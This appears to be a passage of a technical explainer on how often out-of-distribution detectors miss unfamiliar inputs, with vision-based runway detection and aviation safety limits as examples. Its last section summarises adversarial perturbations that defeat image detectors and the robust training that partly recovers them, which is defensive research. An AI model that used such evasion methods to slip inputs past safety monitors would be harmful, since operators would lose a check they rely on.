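# Missed-detection rates of out-of-distribution detectors: why they depend on the type of shift, and what a safety assessment can use

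## What a missed-detection rate is and why aviation wants one

An out-of-distribution detector is software that checks the inputs to a machine-learning model and raises an alarm when an input does not resemble the model's training data. Engineers use these detectors because a neural network produces an output for every input, even when its training gives no basis for one, and often does so with high confidence. The detector's missed-detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it fails to flag. This rate varies greatly with the type of unfamiliar input, which makes it harder to quantify the safety of a whole system.

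Vision-based landing is a useful running example. A camera on the aircraft films the approach, a neural network draws a box around the runway, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small object-detection network to find the runway, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and put a simple detector in front of it. The detector computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It learns the usual range of each property from the training images and flags any new image in which at least one property falls in the extreme tail, for instance the outermost 1%. It would probably flag an image washed out by low sun, because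 of its brightness, but would probably miss a truck parked on an otherwise ordinary runway.

A developer's test results carry over to service only if the images in service come from the same operating space as the test images, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean. The reason to have a detector is to check this condition in flight. The check cannot be certain, because an image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 dimensions and nobody can write down which points in that space are real views from an aircraft. The study therefore treats detectors as statistical tests, each with two error probabilities.

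### Score, threshold and the two error rates

A detector gives each input x a score S(x), with higher scores for less familiar inputs, and flags x when the score reaches a threshold τ. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not. The two error rates are then:

false alarm rate = P( S(x) ≥ τ, given that x is ID )

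missed-detection rate m = P( S(x) < τ, given that x is OOD of a stated type )

Raising τ lowers the false alarm rate and raises the missed-detection rate, m. A missed-detection rate quoted without its false alarm rate is therefore close to meaningless, because a detector can achieve a missed-detection rate of zero by flagging every input. Any developer with a test set can estimate the false alarm rate, but estimating m requires a collection of OOD inputs, and someone has to choose what goes into it.

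Suppose, for example, that ID scores and scores for one type of shift are both normally distributed, the first with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the second with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 1.645 would then flag 5% of ID inputs and miss 25% of the shifted ones.

### AUROC and FPR95

Research papers seldom report m by that name. Their most common figure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs detected against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input scores higher than a randomly drawn ID input, with half credit for ties. A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The invented detector above gets 0.91, even though it misses a quarter of OOD inputs. AUROC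 covers every threshold, including those that would be unacceptable in flight.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does refer to one threshold, but its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. If ID inputs are positive, the threshold accepts 95% of them, and a false positive is an OOD input accepted as ID. FPR95 is then the missed-detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate. If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold catches 95% of them, so the missed-detection rate m is 5% by construction, and FPR95 is the false alarm rate, the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD.

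Both conventions are in use. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positives. It reports that FPR95 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from 34.9% to 9.5% after the network was also trained on a broad collection of outliers. The 9.5% is therefore a false-alarm rate, not a missed-detection rate. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for image classifiers, also counts OOD as positive, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error. Two papers from May 2026 give opposite definitions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines FPR95 as the chance that an OOD input passes as ID, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines it as the rate at which ID inputs are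 taken for OOD. *GOLD* (2025) uses both definitions in a single paragraph. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), on medical images, calls OOD the positive class but sets the threshold at 95% of ID data correctly classified.

For the invented detector, the first convention gives an FPR95 of 25% and the second gives 61%. It is safer to check how the threshold was set than to rely on the name. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by reporting the share of OOD inputs detected at a fixed 5% false alarm rate, and m is one minus that share.

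Runway finding is an object detection task, so scores usually apply to the boxes the network draws rather than to the whole image. If the network draws no box around an unfamiliar object, that object gets no score and is left out of the statistics. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticizes both AUROC and FPR95 on these grounds, because neither can show that the network drew no box around an unknown object. A monitor that scores the whole image, like the one in the running example, does not have this problem.

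### Why 5% is no operating point

A 5% false alarm rate is fine for comparing research methods but too high for an aircraft. A camera that delivers 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and 5% of those is 1,800 false alarms. The runway system runs only during the approach, which Dario and colleagues start 3 nautical miles from the runway. At 140 knots, that takes about 75 seconds, or 750 images, which still means nearly 40 false alarms per landing on average.

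These alarms would tend to come in clusters, since successive images are nearly identical. A designer can require several flagged images in a row before the system reacts, which removes isolated false alarms but helps much less when the runway looks slightly too bright for the whole approach. The designer can also raise the threshold, but the detector then misses more shifted images. To bring the invented detector down to one false alarm an hour at 10 images a second, τ has to rise from 1.645 to about 4.03. This raises the missed-detection rate from 25% to 70% for the same detector and the same shift. Readers therefore can't infer much about a usable system's m from a published FPR95 unless they also know the shape of the score distributions far out in their tails.

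### Near, far, adversarial and faulty inputs

OOD inputs have little in common beyond what they are not. Four kinds matter here, and they overlap at the edges.

A near shift closely resembles the training data, and a far shift is plainly different from it. For a runway network, an airport with unusual paint markings would be near and a picture of a hangar interior would be far. Benchmarks define the two terms differently. In the first version of *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the training data only in content (a semantic shift), while far sets also differ obviously in appearance (a covariate shift). Zhang and colleagues found that division hard to make for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, so they sorted the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" in the ImageNet benchmark therefore partly means "hard to detect", and the poor results on near sets are partly due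 to how the sets were sorted.

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, to make the model or its detector err. It may look almost identical to an ordinary image. Dario and colleagues classify errors on such inputs as errors on ID data, reasoning that the picture looks normal and the failure lies in the network.

Sensor faults come from the equipment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a camera that produces blurred images, a mounting that degrades and lets the sensor vibrate, and a software module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. The unit mismatch would not be visible in an image.

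For covariate shifts, what counts as a miss depends on which inputs the detector ought to flag. Zhang and colleagues class a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution, because a good classifier should still recognise the dog, so they would count an alarm on it as false. Dario and colleagues apply blur, fog and noise to runway images and want their detector to reject the altered images. An alarm on a foggy runway would therefore be an error under the first scheme and a correct detection under the second, and m cannot be calculated until someone has chosen between them.

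### Leaving the ODD, leaving the training distribution, and being wrong

A missed-detection rate does not measure whether a model is outside its permitted conditions or whether it is about to make a mistake. These are separate matters, though people often treat a detector's alarm as a sign of one or the other.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions under which the machine-learning component is designed to work. For the runway network, Dario and colleagues require distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway, clear daylight without fog or rain, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone that belongs to one runway only. A night landing is outside this ODD regardless of the network's output. Much of the check that a flight is within the ODD needs no image analysis, because satellite positioning and inertial sensors can measure whether the aircraft is inside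 the cone.

The training distribution is a property of the data. Ideally the data cover the ODD and nothing else, but when Dario and colleagues compared the public runway dataset LARD with their approach cone, only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) lay inside the cone. They discarded the rest, which would otherwise have left more than a third of the training data in-distribution but outside the ODD. The opposite case, an image inside the ODD but out-of-distribution, is at least as likely. For example, an airport surrounded by red desert can satisfy every condition stated in the ODD and still look like none of the runways in the training set.

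The third is model error, which can hurt people. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish the three. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered by the data. A third sign may be well represented in the data, but the network may still fail to learn it because of how the developers set up the training. An OOD detector would not be expected to flag the third sign, and it may flag many inputs that the network would have handled correctly. Dario and colleagues' network was wrong on about a fifth of its ordinary test images, without any added fog or noise.

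The distinction also affects how to interpret published detectors. Many methods called OOD detectors use the network's confidence or its internal activity. Dario and colleagues would rename them "out-of-model-scope" monitors and judge them by whether they catch errors, because an alarm may reflect an unusual input or uncertainty in the network, and nobody can tell which.

### Probability limits in an aircraft safety assessment

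Aviation wants a number for m because its safety assessments use failure probabilities. The assessor lists the ways a system can fail, rates each by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and shows that failures with worse effects are rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the limits for these failures as average probabilities per flight hour. In this advisory circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration describes an accepted way of meeting its system-safety rule for transport aeroplanes.

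| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
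| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, during work on Concorde, the British regulator put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. It later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. Under the circular, the limits are aids to judgement. "On the order of" allows a factor of three for the two strictest limits, and meeting a number does not by itself prove compliance. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic outcome, whatever its calculated probability.

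Two of the circular's provisions apply to a runway detector. First, when a system protects against an event, such as a cargo fire or a gust, the assessment should account for both the probability of the event and the failure of the protection. For an OOD detector, the event is an unfamiliar input and the failure is a missed detection. Second, when a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the assessor may not average its probability over the hours of cruise. The probability per flight, divided by one hour, has to meet the limit, so for a landing function "per flight hour" in effect means "per landing".

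### The sum the assessor wants to fill in

Put together, these provisions suggest a sum over the types of shift, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

hazard rate = Σ λ_k · m_k · q_k

Here λ_k is how often shift type k occurs per flight hour, m_k is the detector's missed-detection rate for that type, and q_k is the chance that a missed input of that type leads to a hazardous output. Errors on ID inputs need a separate term because OOD detectors aren't meant to catch them.

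Suppose that a wrong runway position without an alarm is a hazardous failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. Suppose also that some type of shift occurs in one landing out of 100, and that the network makes a dangerous error in one in ten of the cases the detector misses. Then m for this type must be no more than 10⁻⁴, even if the whole limit is allotted to this type. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent test cases with no misses. The invented detector described earlier, which misses 25% at a 5% false alarm rate, has 2,500 times the permitted missed-detection rate.

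Each factor has its own difficulties. For λ_k, the FAA publishes accepted probabilities for a few conditions, such as 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind above 20 knots, and lets applicants propose others if they have sound data. Its tables have no entry for low sun, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar airport. Its definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, so adversarial inputs have no λ_k. The factor m_k must use the same unit as λ_k. If λ_k counts encounters with fog, m_k must be the chance of missing a whole encounter, which a test on separate images does not give directly. The factor q_k applies only to the inputs that the detector missed, and these may be easier or harder for the network than the ones it caught.

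Industry is already looking for numbers to use in safety assessments. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, derives performance requirements for a learned runway-alignment function within the standard aircraft safety process. However, it leaves a probability of failure per flight hour to future work.

Replacing all the m_k with a single figure m would simplify the assessment, because the assessor could take m outside the sum and would need only the total of λ_k · q_k. The result is correct only if m is the average of the m_k weighted by λ_k · q_k. In an invented example with two shifts, fog occurs in one landing out of 100, the detector misses 1% of cases, and half of the misses are hazardous. Odd runway markings occur in one landing out of 1,000, the detector misses 60%, and a tenth of the misses are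 hazardous. The hazard rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per landing, and the correct single m is about 2%. A test set with equal numbers of both shifts would give an m of 30.5% and overstate the hazard rate by a factor of 14, while a test set of fog alone would give 1% and understate it by about half. Whether an assessment can use a single m depends on whether anyone can know the weights or find a value that no m_k exceeds.

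## Why subtle shifts are missed more often than gross ones

An OOD detector reduces each image to a single score. It can tell a shifted image from an ordinary one only if the shift changes the score by more than scores already vary among ordinary images. Small changes to an image usually move the score less than large ones, so the detector misses them more often. The difference in miss rates depends on the threshold, and a change that is small for one detector may be large for another.

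### Overlapping score distributions

Suppose that the scores of in-distribution (ID) images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a shift adds d to the mean and leaves the spread alone. The detector misses every shifted image whose score stays below the threshold τ, so

m = Φ(τ − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A false alarm rate of 5% requires a τ of 1.645. One false alarm in 1,000 images requires 3.090, and one in a million requires 4.753.

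| Shift d | AUROC | m at 5% false alarms | m at 1 in 1,000 | m at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 95% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% | 99.5% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.9% | 18% | 77% |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.0007% | 0.2% | 11% |

The missed-detection rate m therefore depends on both the shift strength d and the threshold τ. It is 50% when d equals τ, and it changes fastest there. Raising d from half a unit below τ to half a unit above it lowers m from 69% to 31%, so two laboratories that test the same detector with slightly different amounts of haze can report very different rates without either making a mistake.

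At d = 4 the AUROC is nearly perfect, but with the threshold set for one false alarm in a million images, the detector misses 77% of the shifted images. Meeting the limit of 10⁻⁴ from the landing example at this threshold would require a d of about 8.5.

d is measured in units of the spread of the ID scores, which depends on the training data. A brightness check fitted only to midday images will react strongly to dusk. If the training set also covers dawn and overcast days, the spread is wider and the same darkening produces a smaller d. Doubling the spread halves d, and at a 5% false alarm rate, a fall in d from 4 to 2 raises m from 0.9% to 36%. The network may well handle dusk better after such training, but the detector is less sensitive to it.

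A shift type such as fog also covers many strengths, so its m is an average of the values along the curve at those strengths. In a hypothetical case where half of all fog encounters have d = 1 and the other half have d = 5, the detector misses 74% of the light fog and almost none of the dense fog, or 37% overall. A test at the average strength, d = 3, would give a miss rate of 9%.

Real scores often roughly follow the simple picture. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) plots the scores of several detectors on a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Flipped copies of these photographs scored close to the ID peak, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored further from it. The order was much the same for all the detectors.

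### What each kind of detector measures

The value of d depends on what the detector measures as well as on the image. A pilot would consider a truck on the runway a gross departure from normal, but it hardly changes any of the four image properties that Dario and colleagues' monitor checks, so d is close to zero. Most published detectors use the network's own calculations instead, and they have different kinds of gaps.

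Output-based detectors use a classifier's logits, which are its raw scores for each class, or the probabilities computed from them. The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), treats a low top probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The energy detector uses the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. A shift that adds the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the MSP. Both detectors will accept an unfamiliar object that gives strong evidence for a known class, as a taxiway might for a runway. This is one reason near shifts are hard to detect, since the shifted inputs share most of the features that the network uses to recognise its own classes.

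Feature-distance detectors use the features, the numbers from which the network computes its logits. One measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. Another measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image (KNN). These methods can detect changes that do not affect the output. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, computes the 1,000 ImageNet logits from 2,048 features by a linear formula, so the features can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An output-based detector has a d of zero for all such movements. But feature-distance detectors cannot detect a shift if the earlier layers have removed its effect, because the features are then the same as they would have been without it.

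Activation-statistic detectors use the pattern of activations, which are the strengths of the features. ReAct caps unusually high activations before computing the energy score, on the theory that unfamiliar inputs often produce them. SCALE computes the ratio of the sum of all activations to the sum of the largest ones, then multiplies the activations by an amount that grows with this ratio. The ratio stays the same if the same values occur in different features or if all activations grow in proportion. In either case, SCALE can detect the shift only through the underlying energy score.

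The direction in which the statistics change also varies between networks. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the strongest activations were weaker for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones in a network trained on CIFAR-10, but stronger in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A rule tuned on one network may therefore test for a change in the wrong direction on another.

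Jaziri and colleagues illustrate how the choice of measurement matters. A few black pixels added to an image are obvious in the image but hardly alter the features or the output, whereas an adversarial change is hard to see in the image but alters the features and the output substantially. They also prove that, for nearly any single score, some shifts leave its distribution unchanged. For those shifts d is zero, and a detector set to a 5% false alarm rate misses 95% of the shifted inputs.

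### Corruptions that an encoder removes

Engineers often train networks to give the same answer for a clean image and a blurred one. This helps with the task but removes the evidence that a feature-based detector needs. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, measured this effect for three encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. The encoders were CLIP, which learned to match images with text; DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images and was designed to keep its features stable under corruption; and a ResNet-50. Bhuyan fitted a statistical model to each encoder's features for CIFAR-10 images and treated a low likelihood as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

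The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of shift. The figure in brackets is the missed-detection rate that this AUROC would imply at a 5% false-alarm rate if the in-distribution and shifted scores were both normally distributed with equal spread.

| Encoder | House numbers | New object classes (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 (12%) | 0.841 (59%) | 0.907 (41%) |
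| DINOv2 | 0.859 (55%) | 0.963 (19%) | 0.568 (92%) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 (74%) | 0.770 (73%) | 0.981 (10%) |

Bhuyan calls DINOv2 "nearly blind" to corruptions, and the implied 92% miss rate is barely better than flagging 5% of images at random. Yet the same encoder was the best of the three at detecting new object classes. It separated these from CIFAR-10 better than it separated photographs of house numbers, which look far less like CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 had the opposite profile, so which of these shifts is subtle depends on the encoder.

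A developer can find some of these gaps without any OOD data. Bhuyan blurred ordinary test images, added noise, and recorded how far the average log-likelihood fell. It fell by 81 for DINOv2, 282 for CLIP and 4,171 for ResNet-50. Ranking six statistical models, two per encoder, by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on corrupted images. But six models is a small sample, and blur and noise resemble the corruptions in the test set. And the probe can only reveal insensitivity to corruptions the developer thinks to apply.

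Bhuyan's remedy is to run all three encoders and use whichever gives the strongest alarm. The combination reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 on each of four shifts (the three in the table and a set of textures). Combining detectors also increases false alarms. Three independent detectors that each flag 5% of ordinary images will together flag about 14%, so each can flag only about 1.7% if the total is to stay at 5%. The combination can only help with shifts that at least one encoder picks up.

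### Near and far image sets

Most published figures for near and far shifts come from the ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. Its near sets are SSB-hard, whose categories are closely related to ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose creators checked by hand that it contains no ImageNet objects. The far sets are iNaturalist (wild species), Textures (surface patterns) and OpenImage-O (a broad mix of photographs). Guglielmo and Masana list results for more than 20 detectors on a ResNet-50.

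They report FPR95, and their average scores are consistent with those figures only if OOD images are the positive class. Each percentage below is therefore the share of ordinary ImageNet images that the detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD set.

| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74% | 57% | 43% | 61% | 50% |
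| Energy | 77% | 61% | 31% | 46% | 38% |
| KNN | 83% | 58% | 41% | 17% | 44% |
| Mahalanobis | 92% | 79% | 74% | 43% | 72% |
| SCALE | 68% | 52% | 10% | 12% | 28% |

Near sets are generally harder to detect than far sets. SCALE has the best result of all the detectors on SSB-hard, a near set, but it still has to flag 68% of ordinary images to catch 95% of that set. For iNaturalist, a far set, it has to flag only 10%. But for MSP, the far set Textures is slightly harder than the near set NINCO. Results also vary among the far sets, with KNN handling Textures much better than the other two.

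Guglielmo and Masana do not report missed-detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate, but they give the mean and spread of the energy score for each set, from which d can be calculated. The distance d from ordinary images is about 0.7 standard deviations for SSB-hard, 0.9 for NINCO and 1.3 for each of the three far sets. If the scores were normal with the reported spreads, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would miss about 89% of the images in each near set and between 71% and 79% of those in the far sets. The true miss rates for the far sets are probably lower, since the measured AUROCs are slightly higher than normal distributions would give.

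This comparison is somewhat circular because Zhang and colleagues sorted their sets partly by how well detectors did on them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) avoids this by grouping OOD sets into near, mid and far according to their distance from the training set in CLIP's feature space. A set's group therefore depends on the training data. House numbers, for example, are a mid shift for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but a far shift for one trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

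In their results, the best-ranked detectors change with how far the shift is from the training data. For convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. For vision transformers, a newer design, the best detectors were mainly those that measure how poorly a low-dimensional summary of the training features can reproduce a new image's features. A developer who chooses a detector for its results on gross shifts may therefore get one that does poorly on subtle shifts.

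Changes in appearance can also outweigh changes in content in a detector's score. In a further test, Guglielmo and Masana counted photographs of known objects with an altered appearance as ID, so a detector should accept them. This lowered KNN's AUROC on SSB-hard from 0.63 to 0.44. A value below 0.5 means that, more often than not, the detector scored an image from the enlarged ID set as more anomalous than an image of an unknown object.

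### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examines how much of the variation comes from the shift and how much from the model. It compares 56 models with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet) but different training methods. Some were trained on heavily altered images, some partly without labels, some against adversarial attacks, and some with recent recipes that aim for maximum accuracy. The paper evaluates 21 detectors on each model against eight OOD sets in four categories. The near and far categories contain the five sets described above. The extreme category contains handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the synthetic category contains artificial images that test for specific weaknesses, such as the response to sensor failures.

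They then attributed 34% of the variance in AUROC to the OOD category, the largest share. The pairing of model and detector accounted for 21%, the model alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. How well a detector works therefore depends partly on the network it runs on, and no detector was best for all 56 networks.

The 34% depends on the choice of test sets. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near category, the share due to category dropped below 7%, and the share due to the pairing rose to about a third. Nearly all of the category effect therefore came from the gap between the near sets and the other sets. The percentages also describe AUROC, so they do not apply directly to m at a threshold strict enough for an aircraft.

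In this study, OOD detection improved with network accuracy only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. Beyond that, average detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, contrary to the common assumption that more accurate networks detect better. Detectors based on distances or on broader statistics of the features, such as KNN and Gram, were more stable across training methods than those that rely on a particular pattern of activations.

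### Far inputs that detectors accept

ReAct shows how badly a far shift can go wrong after a change in training. On the original ResNet-50 it catches 95% of iNaturalist images while flagging 17% of ordinary ones. Krumpl and colleagues repeated the test with three networks trained by newer methods:

| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary images flagged when ReAct catches 95% of iNaturalist |
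|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 17% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images) | 77.6% | 40% |
| CutMix (pastes patches between images) | 78.6% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 (both, with further regularization) | 80.9% | 89% |

Flagging images at random would require 95%, so ReAct is close to useless with the most accurate network. The OOD images were the same throughout. The newer methods compress the features and push many more activations towards zero, which erases the high activations that ReAct cuts off. Retraining the network therefore invalidates the detector's measured m for a safety assessment, even if the detector itself is unchanged.

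Krumpl and colleagues also found that results often varied most between models on the extreme and synthetic categories, which should be easy to detect. They suggest that the last layers of a network keep little of the information that distinguishes very simple images, such as a white digit on black. Gram, which also uses earlier layers, performed notably well there.

A detector sometimes ranks gross shifts as more familiar than ordinary images. RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of an intermediate feature map before scoring, has an AUROC of 0.40 on iNaturalist in Guglielmo and Masana's results. In the normal model, this means that d is negative and m at a 5% false alarm rate is above 95%. ASH-S, a relative of SCALE, averages 0.90 over the five near and far sets on ResNet-50 but 0.27 on ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent network. ConvNeXt, unlike ResNet-50, does not set negative activations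 to zero before its final step, so the sum in the ratio that ASH-S uses can be tiny or negative, which makes the ratio meaningless.

### Detectable shifts and harmful shifts

A missed shift matters only if the network then makes a dangerous error, which is the factor q in the hazard sum. Detectability is a poor guide to it. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, propose a score that responds to a shift only as far as it affects the model's output. Let p be the density of the training data, q̃ the density in service, and f the model's output. Their measure is

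S = − E[ ∇f(x) · ∇log( q̃(x) / p(x) ) ]

with the average taken over inputs in service. The first factor, ∇f, describes how the output responds to small changes in each input variable. The second describes the direction in which the data have moved. If the two are at right angles, S is zero, however far the data have moved. If they line up, a small shift can produce a large value.

In a controlled experiment, Kozyra and Reinert shifted the data in different directions and compared S with a score based on density alone. The density score was nearly the same for every direction, but both the model's error and S peaked when the shift ran along the direction to which the model was sensitive. On image benchmarks with perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, TASTE was competitive with established detectors, with gains that depended on the kind of shift. The two approaches also define a miss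 differently. If a density-based detector accepts a large but harmless shift, that counts as a miss, whereas TASTE is meant to accept such shifts.

Existing detectors differ in how closely they track errors. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.68, because it responds to low network confidence whatever the cause. Gram scored 0.90 in both comparisons, but its AUROC for separating correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones was 0.50, no better than chance. An assessor who replaced MSP with Gram could improve m for some shifts but lose the warning about misclassified ID images.

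The most worrying shifts do considerable damage to a model's performance but barely change the detector's score. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found one outside the field of images. They tested five models that analyse computer programs under five types of shift, including programs by new authors, programs from a later period and programs with a different syntactic structure. The change in syntax reduced classification accuracy by 12.6% to 15.7%, yet every detector they tried had an AUROC below 0.59 for this shift. Under the normal model, a detector with such an AUROC misses more than 90% of the shifted programs at a 5% false alarm rate.

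## Adversarial inputs and the worst-case missed-detection rate

An OOD detector misses some natural shifts because they happen to leave its score almost unchanged. An adversary searches for such changes, so the missed-detection rate for adversarial inputs is a different quantity from the rate for fog or unknown objects.

### Two definitions of a miss

For a natural shift, m is an average over inputs as they occur. For an adversary, it is the share of OOD inputs for which some permitted alteration escapes detection. If δ is the alteration and ε its largest permitted size, the two rates are:

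average rate: m = P( S(x) < τ, given that x is OOD of a stated type )

worst-case rate: m*(ε) = P( S(x + δ) < τ for at least one δ no larger than ε, given that x is OOD of a stated type )

The two are equal when ε is zero, and m* can only rise as ε grows. Most image studies limit the change to any single pixel value, usually to 8/255. On the common scale from 0 to 255, this is a change of at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range, which is hard to see.

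The worst-case rate m* assumes an adversary who finds a working alteration whenever one exists. Real attackers miss some of these alterations, especially if they cannot inspect the network. But m* is an average over starting images, and an attacker who can also choose the starting image needs only one that works.

Small changes to an image can move a detector's score a long way because their effects add up. Suppose the score responds linearly, and equally strongly, to each of the n values in an image. Random changes mostly cancel, so they typically move the score in proportion to √n, while the worst alteration moves it in proportion to n. For the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 colour image, the worst alteration moves the score nearly 900 times as far as random changes of the same size. Real networks are not linear and respond to some pixels more than others, so this ratio is only illustrative.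 In the normal-score example, an attack that lowers every shifted score by 4 units reduces d from 4 to 0 and raises m at a 5% false alarm rate from 0.9% to 95%.

### How far ordinary detectors fall

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that standard benchmarks such as OpenOOD leave out adversarial inputs. The paper also distinguishes attacks on the underlying classifier from attacks on the detector itself. Only attacks on the detector test m*, because an alteration that changes the classifier's answer may leave the detector's score high.

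In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) tested a detector that uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, with some CIFAR-10 classes as ID and the others as OOD. The AUROC was 0.899 on unaltered images, 0.138 when the attack altered the OOD images, and 0.027 when it altered the ID images too. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the first fall would correspond to a rise in m from about 44% to 99.9% at a 5% false alarm rate. The second fall gives no further information about m, because altering ID images makes the detector flag ordinary inputs, which raises the false alarm rate. For a runway monitor, this would mean needless go-arounds.

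Detectors perform much worse when larger alterations are permitted. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, altered OOD images for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC of the MSP detector was 0.58 with a limit of 2/255, 0.25 with 4/255 and 0.04 with 8/255. A detector based on the distance to the boundaries between classes did better, at 0.70, 0.44 and 0.18, but at the two larger limits both detectors usually ranked altered OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution images.

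A detector's performance under attack also depends on what the attacker knows. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) compared three attackers on a detector trained to resist them, with CIFAR-100 images as OOD. The AUROC was 0.857 without an attack and 0.679 against an attacker with full access to the network. Attackers without that access did less damage but still lowered the AUROC, to 0.783 when they prepared the alterations on a different detector and to 0.784 when they could only submit images and observe the output.

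### What robust training recovers and what it costs

HALO trains a classifier to predict the class of ID images and to spread its probability evenly across the classes for images from a separate outlier set. Two further terms in the training loss penalize the classifier if its output changes when a simulated adversary alters either kind of image, and a last term limits the drop in accuracy on unaltered images.

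The table gives the AUROC averaged over six OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Outlier exposure trains on outliers but not on attacked images. TRADES trains on adversarially altered ID images, and ATOM trains on adversarially altered outliers. ATD trains a separate detector on the features of a robust classifier.

| Training method | No attack | OOD altered | ID altered | Both altered |
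|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| TRADES | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| ATOM | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
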